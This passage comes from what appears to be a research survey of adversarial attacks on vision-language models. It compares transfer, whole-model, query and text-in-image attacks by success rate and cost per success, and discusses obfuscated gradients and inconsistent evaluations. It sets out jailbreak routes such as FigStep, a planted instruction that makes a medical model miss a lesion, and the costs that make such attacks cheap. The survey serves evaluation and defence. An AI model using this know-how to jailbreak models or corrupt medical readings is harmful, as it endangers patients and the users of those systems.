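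Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack, their transfer attack on image content, against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning didn't consistently lower the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% at high effort. In one example, the attack failed when the model answered immediately, but the model described the target content after reasoning.

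Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify the attack, but the rise is weak evidence for that. Their whole-number percentages suggest that they used about 100 images per setting, as in several of their other tests, and a six-point difference in a sample that small could easily be chance. The lack of a clear fall is more informative, because an effect as large as the one OpenAI reported would have shown up.

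The two studies are compatible because they tested different models against different kinds of attack. OpenAI's attacks came mostly through text, where the model still has its original instructions and, with more time to reason, can detect that a planted command conflicts with them. O-Attack changes the vectors the language model receives. If a picture of a boat produces vectors that represent sheep, further reasoning starts from that error and may even discount remaining traces of the boat that would have revealed the attack.

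The measures of success also differ. OpenAI mostly tested whether an attacker could make a model act against its instructions, whereas Nie and colleagues measured how closely a caption matched a target. A model that reasons longer may write a better caption of whatever it seems to see, which would raise the score even if the attack worked no better.

False text in images falls between the two cases. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested o4-mini-high, a reasoning model at its high setting, on surgical videos, and it still lost most of its accuracy when false text was on screen. They didn't compare it with a model using less reasoning, so the reasoning may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect the model.

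### Why defenders still need whole-model gradients

Some defences stop gradient attacks without making the model more robust. If a developer multiplies all of PaliGemma 2's logits by 100, for example, the most likely answer for every picture stays the same. But with logits of 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go", the gap grows from 1.3 to 130, and the probability of "stop" rounds to exactly 1. In an untargeted attack, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the "stop" logit is that probability minus 1, which is now zero. The gradients for the other logits are zero too, so PGD doesn't change any pixels and its measured success rate is 0%.

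The model is as fragile as before. An attacker who uses the difference between the two logits as the loss, as NVIDIA did, gets a usable gradient. Rounding, random changes and very long computations can hide gradients in similar ways, often unintentionally.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these completely and one partly. The broken defences included random resizing and transformations such as cropping and JPEG compression, which is a good reason to be careful with the image-processing results above.

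AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard test of robustness. It runs four attacks: two versions of APGD, one of which uses a loss that scaling the logits doesn't affect, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, and an attack that uses only queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one of more than 50 defended classifiers.

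Weak attacks make even undefended models look more robust than they are. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack on OpenFlamingo rarely succeeded with 100 steps but usually did with 5,000. Schlarmann and colleagues found that computing at higher numerical precision also makes the attack stronger. To save time, they ran a half-precision attack first and used the higher-precision one only on images where the first had failed.

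Two results from earlier sections look like warning signs of this kind. ZO-SPSA, which only estimates gradients, appeared to do twice as well as PGD on LLaVA. Mia and Amini's PGD attack did slightly worse with a budget of 64/255 than with 32/255, although the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. These models had no defence, so the cause was probably poor optimisation or a noisy test. But a developer who saw either pattern on a defended model should distrust the defence.

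An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because another attack might succeed on the pictures where it failed. PRAF-Attack's 42.7% after DiffPure therefore means that at least 42.7% of those pictures can be turned into the chosen target within the budget, and the true share could be much higher. A whole-model attack through the complete defence usually gives a much tighter lower bound, and developers can run one because they have the weights. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, so the 31.9% that Shahgir and colleagues measured for PRAF-Attack on GPT-6.1 Sol may reflect a robust model or surrogates that resemble it poorly.

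## Cost and success side by side

The table lists one or two attacks for each route. M marks a measured figure, E marks an estimate or calculation, and a dash marks an unreported figure. The compute estimates assume a 7-billion-parameter victim model and 640 tokens.

| Route and example | Access needed | Goal | TFLOPs per image | GPU memory | Queries | One-off cost | Success, open models | Success, closed models |
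|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, APGD with 10,000 steps | All weights | Chosen text | 179,000 (E) | 17 GB (E) | 0 | None | 100% (M) | Impossible without weights |
| Whole model, reusable jailbreak image | All weights | Harmful answers | 0 after the first | 62 GB (M) | 0 | 6 GPU hours (M) | 30%, against 9% unaltered (M) | 0–1% by transfer (M) |
| Encoder only, VEAttack | Encoder weights | Spoiled captions | 70 (E) | 3 GB (M) | 0 | None | Caption score down 94% (M) | – |
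| Surrogates, PRAF-Attack with five encoders | None | Chosen content | 893 (E) | – | 0 | None | 73% (M) | 32–69% (M) |
| Generator, SPARK | None | Chosen content | 0.37 (E) | – | 0 | 13.1 million TFLOPs (M) | 53% (M) | – |
| Universal perturbation | None | Chosen content | About 0 | – | 0 | 24,000 gradient steps per target (E) | – | 16–62% (M) |
| Surrogates and queries, AttackVLM | Text answers | Chosen content | 7,200 (E) | – | 800 (E) | None | Similarity 0.54–0.85 (M) | – |
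| Queries alone, ZO-SPSA | Token probabilities | Harmful answers | 0 after the first | 30 GB (M) | 100,000 (E) | 48 GPU hours (M) | 61%, against 9% unaltered (M) | – |
| Harmful request in an image, FigStep | Text answers | Jailbreak | 45 (E) | None | 5 (M) | None | 83% (M) | – |
| False label on a note | None | Wrong answer | 0 | None | 0 | None | Accuracy down 14–47 points (M) | Accuracy down 3–15 points (M) |
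| Planted instruction in a medical image | None | Missed lesion | 0 | None | 0 | None | – | 33–67% (M) |

The cost columns are roughly comparable across rows, but the success columns are not, because the goals, models, budgets and judges differ. It is safer to compare success rates from a single study.

### Cost per success

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p (the attack success rate), an attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is c/p. The table applies this formula to the test by Shahgir and colleagues on six open models. It excludes the cost of training the two generators, SPARK and AnyAttack.

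| Attack | TFLOPs per image | ASR, familiar classes | TFLOPs per success | ASR, ObjectNet | TFLOPs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack, three encoders | 57.0 | 61.6% | 93 | 43.0% | 133 |
| MPCAttack | 56.1 | 48.5% | 116 | 31.6% | 178 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 1,366 | 50.5% | 2,705 | 30.7% | 4,450 |
| SPARK, four passes | 0.373 | 53.4% | 0.7 | 19.9% | 1.9 |
| AnyAttack | 0.013 | 0.4% | 3.3 | 1.2% | 1.1 |

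AnyAttack takes less compute per success than PRAF-Attack on both test sets, and less than SPARK on ObjectNet, although it fails on about 99 images out of 100. The figure is correct, but hardly any attacker could use it, because the formula assumes things that aren't true of AnyAttack.

The formula assumes that the attacker can try again after a failure. AnyAttack's noise depends only on the target picture, so a second run with the same target gives the same noise. If that noise fails on the one photograph an attacker needs, rerunning AnyAttack with the same target won't help. The formula fits better when the attacker has thousands of photographs and doesn't care which of them succeed.

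Even for attacks with a random start, some image pairs are harder than others. If pair i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try, the average cost of getting every pair to work is

c × average(1/pᵢ), which is never less than c / average(pᵢ)

Suppose half the pairs succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%, so the simple formula gives two attempts per success. The true average is 5.6, because the hard pairs need ten attempts each on average.

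The attacker also has to find out which attempts worked, and the formula leaves out the compute this takes. Checking an image takes at least one forward pass through the victim model, or about 9 TFLOPs for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is 24 times what SPARK uses to make the image. With one check per attempt, the compute per success rises from 0.7 to about 18 TFLOPs for SPARK and from 93 to about 107 TFLOPs for PRAF-Attack, so SPARK's advantage shrinks from a factor of about 130 to a factor of six. An attacker who posts altered images without checking them avoids this extra compute but doesn't learn which ones failed.

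Finally, the formula ignores training and the consequences of failure. SPARK must alter about 267,000 images before its compute per success, including training, falls to PRAF-Attack's on familiar classes. Without accounting for the difference in success rates, the figure was 231,000. The attacker may also lose an account after a failed attempt, which a count of operations doesn't include.

Each success takes more compute on commercial models. At the success rates Shahgir and colleagues report, the five-encoder version of PRAF-Attack takes about 1,290 TFLOPs per success on Claude Opus 5.5, 1,960 on Gemini 4 Argon and 2,800 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Starting from SPARK's perturbation lowers the GPT-6.1 Sol figure to about 2,430.

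### When transfer costs as much as a whole-model attack

One gradient step through a 7-billion-parameter VLM takes about 18 TFLOPs. PRAF-Attack with five encoders takes as much compute as 50 such steps, and M-Attack-V2 takes as much as 76. A 100-step attack using gradients through the whole model would take about 1,800 TFLOPs per success if it always succeeded, which is less than M-Attack-V2 took per success on the open models in Shahgir and colleagues' test.

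Whether 100 steps are enough depends on the goal and the perturbation budget. When Schlarmann and Hein tried to make OpenFlamingo write an exact text at 1/255, 100 steps succeeded 12% of the time, or 833 steps per success. Runs of 500 steps took 893 steps per success, and runs of 5,000 took about 6,000. At 833 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 15,000 TFLOPs per success, more than any transfer attack in the table above. But producing an exact sentence at 1/255 is much harder than producing a loosely matching description at 16/255, so this comparison isn't fair either.

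The victim's size also matters. With 4,000 tokens instead of 640, a step takes 112 TFLOPs, and PRAF-Attack's whole run uses as much compute as eight steps. A transfer attack's compute depends only on its surrogates, so as victims grow, it needs less compute relative to a direct gradient attack.

### GPU time and money

GPU time per success is the run time divided by the success rate. The A100 column uses the times and average success rates that Wang and colleagues report for six commercial models. The RTX 4090 column uses the times and average success rates that Nie and colleagues report for six commercial models, some of which are different.

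| Attack | Seconds per success, A100 | Seconds per success, RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | 127 | 113 |
| PRAF-Attack | 146 | – |
| M-Attack-V2 | 232 | 409 |
| M-Attack | 243 | – |
| FOA-Attack | 512 | 615 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 560 | – |
| O-Attack, three crops | – | 120 |
| O-Attack, ten crops | – | 301 |

The attacks with the highest success rates do not use the least compute per success. PRAF-Attack succeeds more often than MPCAttack but takes longer per image, so it needs slightly more time per success. O-Attack's seven additional crops raise its success rate by about ten percentage points and multiply its compute per success by 2.5. The stronger attack can still need less time per success on a resistant victim such as GPT-5.4, where PRAF-Attack takes 180 seconds and MPCAttack takes 222.

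GPU rental prices differ between providers and change often, so these estimates use an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour. At that price, the attacks in the table cost 3 to 17 cents per success. At $3 an hour, they would cost 9 to 51 cents. Making a jailbreak image with whole-model gradients takes three to nine GPU hours, which costs $3 to $9 at $1 an hour. ZO-SPSA takes 22 to 55 hours, which costs $22 to $55 at the same rate.

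Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, so the price of a query depends on the model, the size of the image and the length of the answer. At an assumed price of one cent per query, FigStep's five attempts cost $0.05, AttackVLM's 800 queries cost $8, and ZO-SPSA's 100,000 queries cost $1,000.

The ranking doesn't depend much on these assumptions. PRAF-Attack needs 4 cents of GPU time per success, and AttackVLM's queries would cost more than that unless each one cost less than one two-hundredth of a cent. Transfer attacks cost so little, probably less than the attacker's own working time, that price is unlikely to deter anyone who already knows how to run them.

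### What happened to M-Attack's 90%

The title of Li and colleagues' 2025 paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Nie and colleagues tested the same attack a year later, it succeeded on 29.1% of pairs against GPT-5.4. All the tests below used 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Tested by | Victim | Image pairs | Similarity needed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
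| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | 100 | Above 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | Above 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | o1 | 100 | Above 0.3 | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 68.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.6 | 47.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 29.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 23.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 9.8% |

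The title is accurate for the test that Li and colleagues used, but that test was lenient. The attack did less well on their keyword measure, where GPT-4.5's description contained at least one of the target's keywords in 82% of cases, at least half in 53%, and all in 15%. The title also names only OpenAI's models. In the same study, M-Attack succeeded on 78% of images with Gemini 2.0, 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

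Wang and colleagues' results help separate the effect of the test from that of the victim model. The success rate on GPT-4o was 95% in Li and colleagues' test and 68.1% in Wang and colleagues' test, a difference of 27 points that comes from the threshold, the images and perhaps the judge. Within Wang and colleagues' test, the rate was another 45 points lower on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o. The change of model therefore accounts for roughly 45 of the 72 points lost, or almost two-thirds of the decline.

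GPT-5.4's resistance could come from an image encoder less like CLIP or from training on altered images, possibly using the code and finished images that Li and colleagues had published. The scoring could also account for some of the drop in similarity, because the victim model writes the two captions that the judge compares, and more specific captions may get lower scores. But M-Attack's average similarity fell from 0.54 on GPT-4o to 0.26 on GPT-5.4, which is probably too large a drop for caption wording alone to explain.

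If OpenAI did train against such images, the protection is narrow, because O-Attack, which uses the same three surrogates as M-Attack, still succeeded on 77.2% of pairs with GPT-5.4. M-Attack succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (52.7%) than on Claude 4.6 (44.2%). Both rates are higher than those Li and colleagues got on older Claude models, even though they used a looser threshold.

#### Same attack, same model, different result

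Success rates can differ even when the attack, the victim and the threshold are nominally the same. Li and colleagues measured 42% for AnyAttack on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, but Lu and colleagues measured 6.1%. The judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because Li and colleagues' keyword test gave a similar result, with at least one keyword in 44% of descriptions. The two teams may have run different versions of AnyAttack or chosen targets of different difficulty. Li and colleagues' result also makes AnyAttack's failure in later tests less clear-cut.

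Nie et al. and Wang et al. ran almost identical tests and got similar averages for the older attacks, but their results for individual models differ. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 66.7% of pairs with "Gemini 3.1" in one study and 43.8% in the other. With 1,000 pairs, chance explains only about four points of that gap. Nie et al. used Flash-Lite, while Wang et al. name only the model family, so they may not have tested the same model.

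Success rates also depend on the choice of judge. On ObjectNet, PRAF-Attack's success rate was 53.6% under the stricter of Shahgir and colleagues' two judges and 68.6% under the more lenient one. That 15-point difference is larger than the gain many papers report from a new method.

Papers also differ in goal and budget. With half the usual budget, Li and colleagues still succeeded in 82% of attacks on GPT-4o but only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

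### Attacks tested on the same models

Within a study, attack rankings are much more consistent across models than success rates. Wang and colleagues ran eight attacks on 12 models, and at a threshold of 0.5 the attacks ranked in the same order on every model: PRAF-Attack, MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2, FOA-Attack, M-Attack, AdvDiffVLM, AnyAttack and COA. Success rates for a single attack varied widely across those models, from 23.0% to 68.1% for M-Attack.

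Even these rankings depend on the settings. MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 swap places on GPT-4o when the threshold rises to 0.8. They also swap places in Shahgir and colleagues' test, which gives all attacks the same three encoders. Wang and colleagues use each attack's default encoders, so their ranking partly reflects the choice of encoders. That makes it more suitable for an attacker choosing a finished tool than for a researcher who wants to know which loss works best.

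All eight attacks are transfer attacks or generators, however. Comparisons between different routes are rarer and smaller:

| Routes compared | Victim | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (APGD) and encoder (VEAttack) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Similar damage | Encoder took a third of the time |
| Whole model and queries (ZO-SPSA) | Three VLMs from 2023 | Whole model better on two of three | Queries took six to eight times as long |
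| Surrogates (PRAF-Attack) and generator (SPARK) | Six open VLMs | 61.6% and 53.4% | Generator used 150 times less compute, before training |
| Optimised images, optimised text and written prompts | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | Text in an image best, at 69% | Compute unreported |

The last comparison, from the FigStep paper, covers the most routes but only one old model. OmniSafeBench-MM (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a shared benchmark and toolbox for multimodal jailbreak attacks and defences, should make broader comparisons under one judge easier. To also compare costs, researchers would need to record the queries, GPU memory and arithmetic operations each attack uses, and include readable text as a baseline.

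### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities argue that research on adversarial attacks has drifted away from practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team couldn't identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack.

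The argument is strongest in network security, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect intrusions from network traffic. Real attackers don't have the detector's weights, and operators don't let outsiders query it. Traffic features also constrain each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. The most practical attacks are therefore simple changes that need neither gradients nor queries.

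These obstacles are much weaker for VLMs. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and companies sell query access to closed ones. An attacker can change each pixel independently and still have a valid image. Transfer attacks work without the target model's weights and cost a few cents per success.

Attackers may still choose simpler methods more often. Someone who wants a harmful answer can write the request in an image within minutes, and someone who wants to mislead a medical model can add a line of text. A rational attacker would use gradient-based attacks mainly when people must not notice the change or when text doesn't work, as in getting a forbidden picture past automatic moderation.

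The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that gradient attacks aren't happening. A moderator can see a note with a false label on it, but a picture altered within a small pixel budget may look normal, and if it gets past the model, nobody has a reason to examine it. Investigators would therefore find fewer gradient attacks than text attacks even if both were equally common, though this doesn't show that gradient attacks happen.

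An attacker without gradients may still optimise an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who work much like GCG, the gradient-guided text optimiser, but pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. A defence that only hides gradients could therefore still fail against random search. In that study, searching more candidates per step generally helped little beyond a certain point, because the gradient already identifies the changes that matter.

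Evaluators have a different reason to use gradients, since they also want to find weaknesses that today's attackers would miss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

People who protect images also compute gradients, and they have no simpler substitute. A shop could write misleading text across its product photographs, but customers would see it. Shahgir and colleagues cite Glaze, which alters artworks so that image generators can't easily copy an artist's style. People who use such tools aren't attackers in Apruzzese and colleagues' sense, because they alter their own pictures, but they need small changes that work on models they can't inspect.
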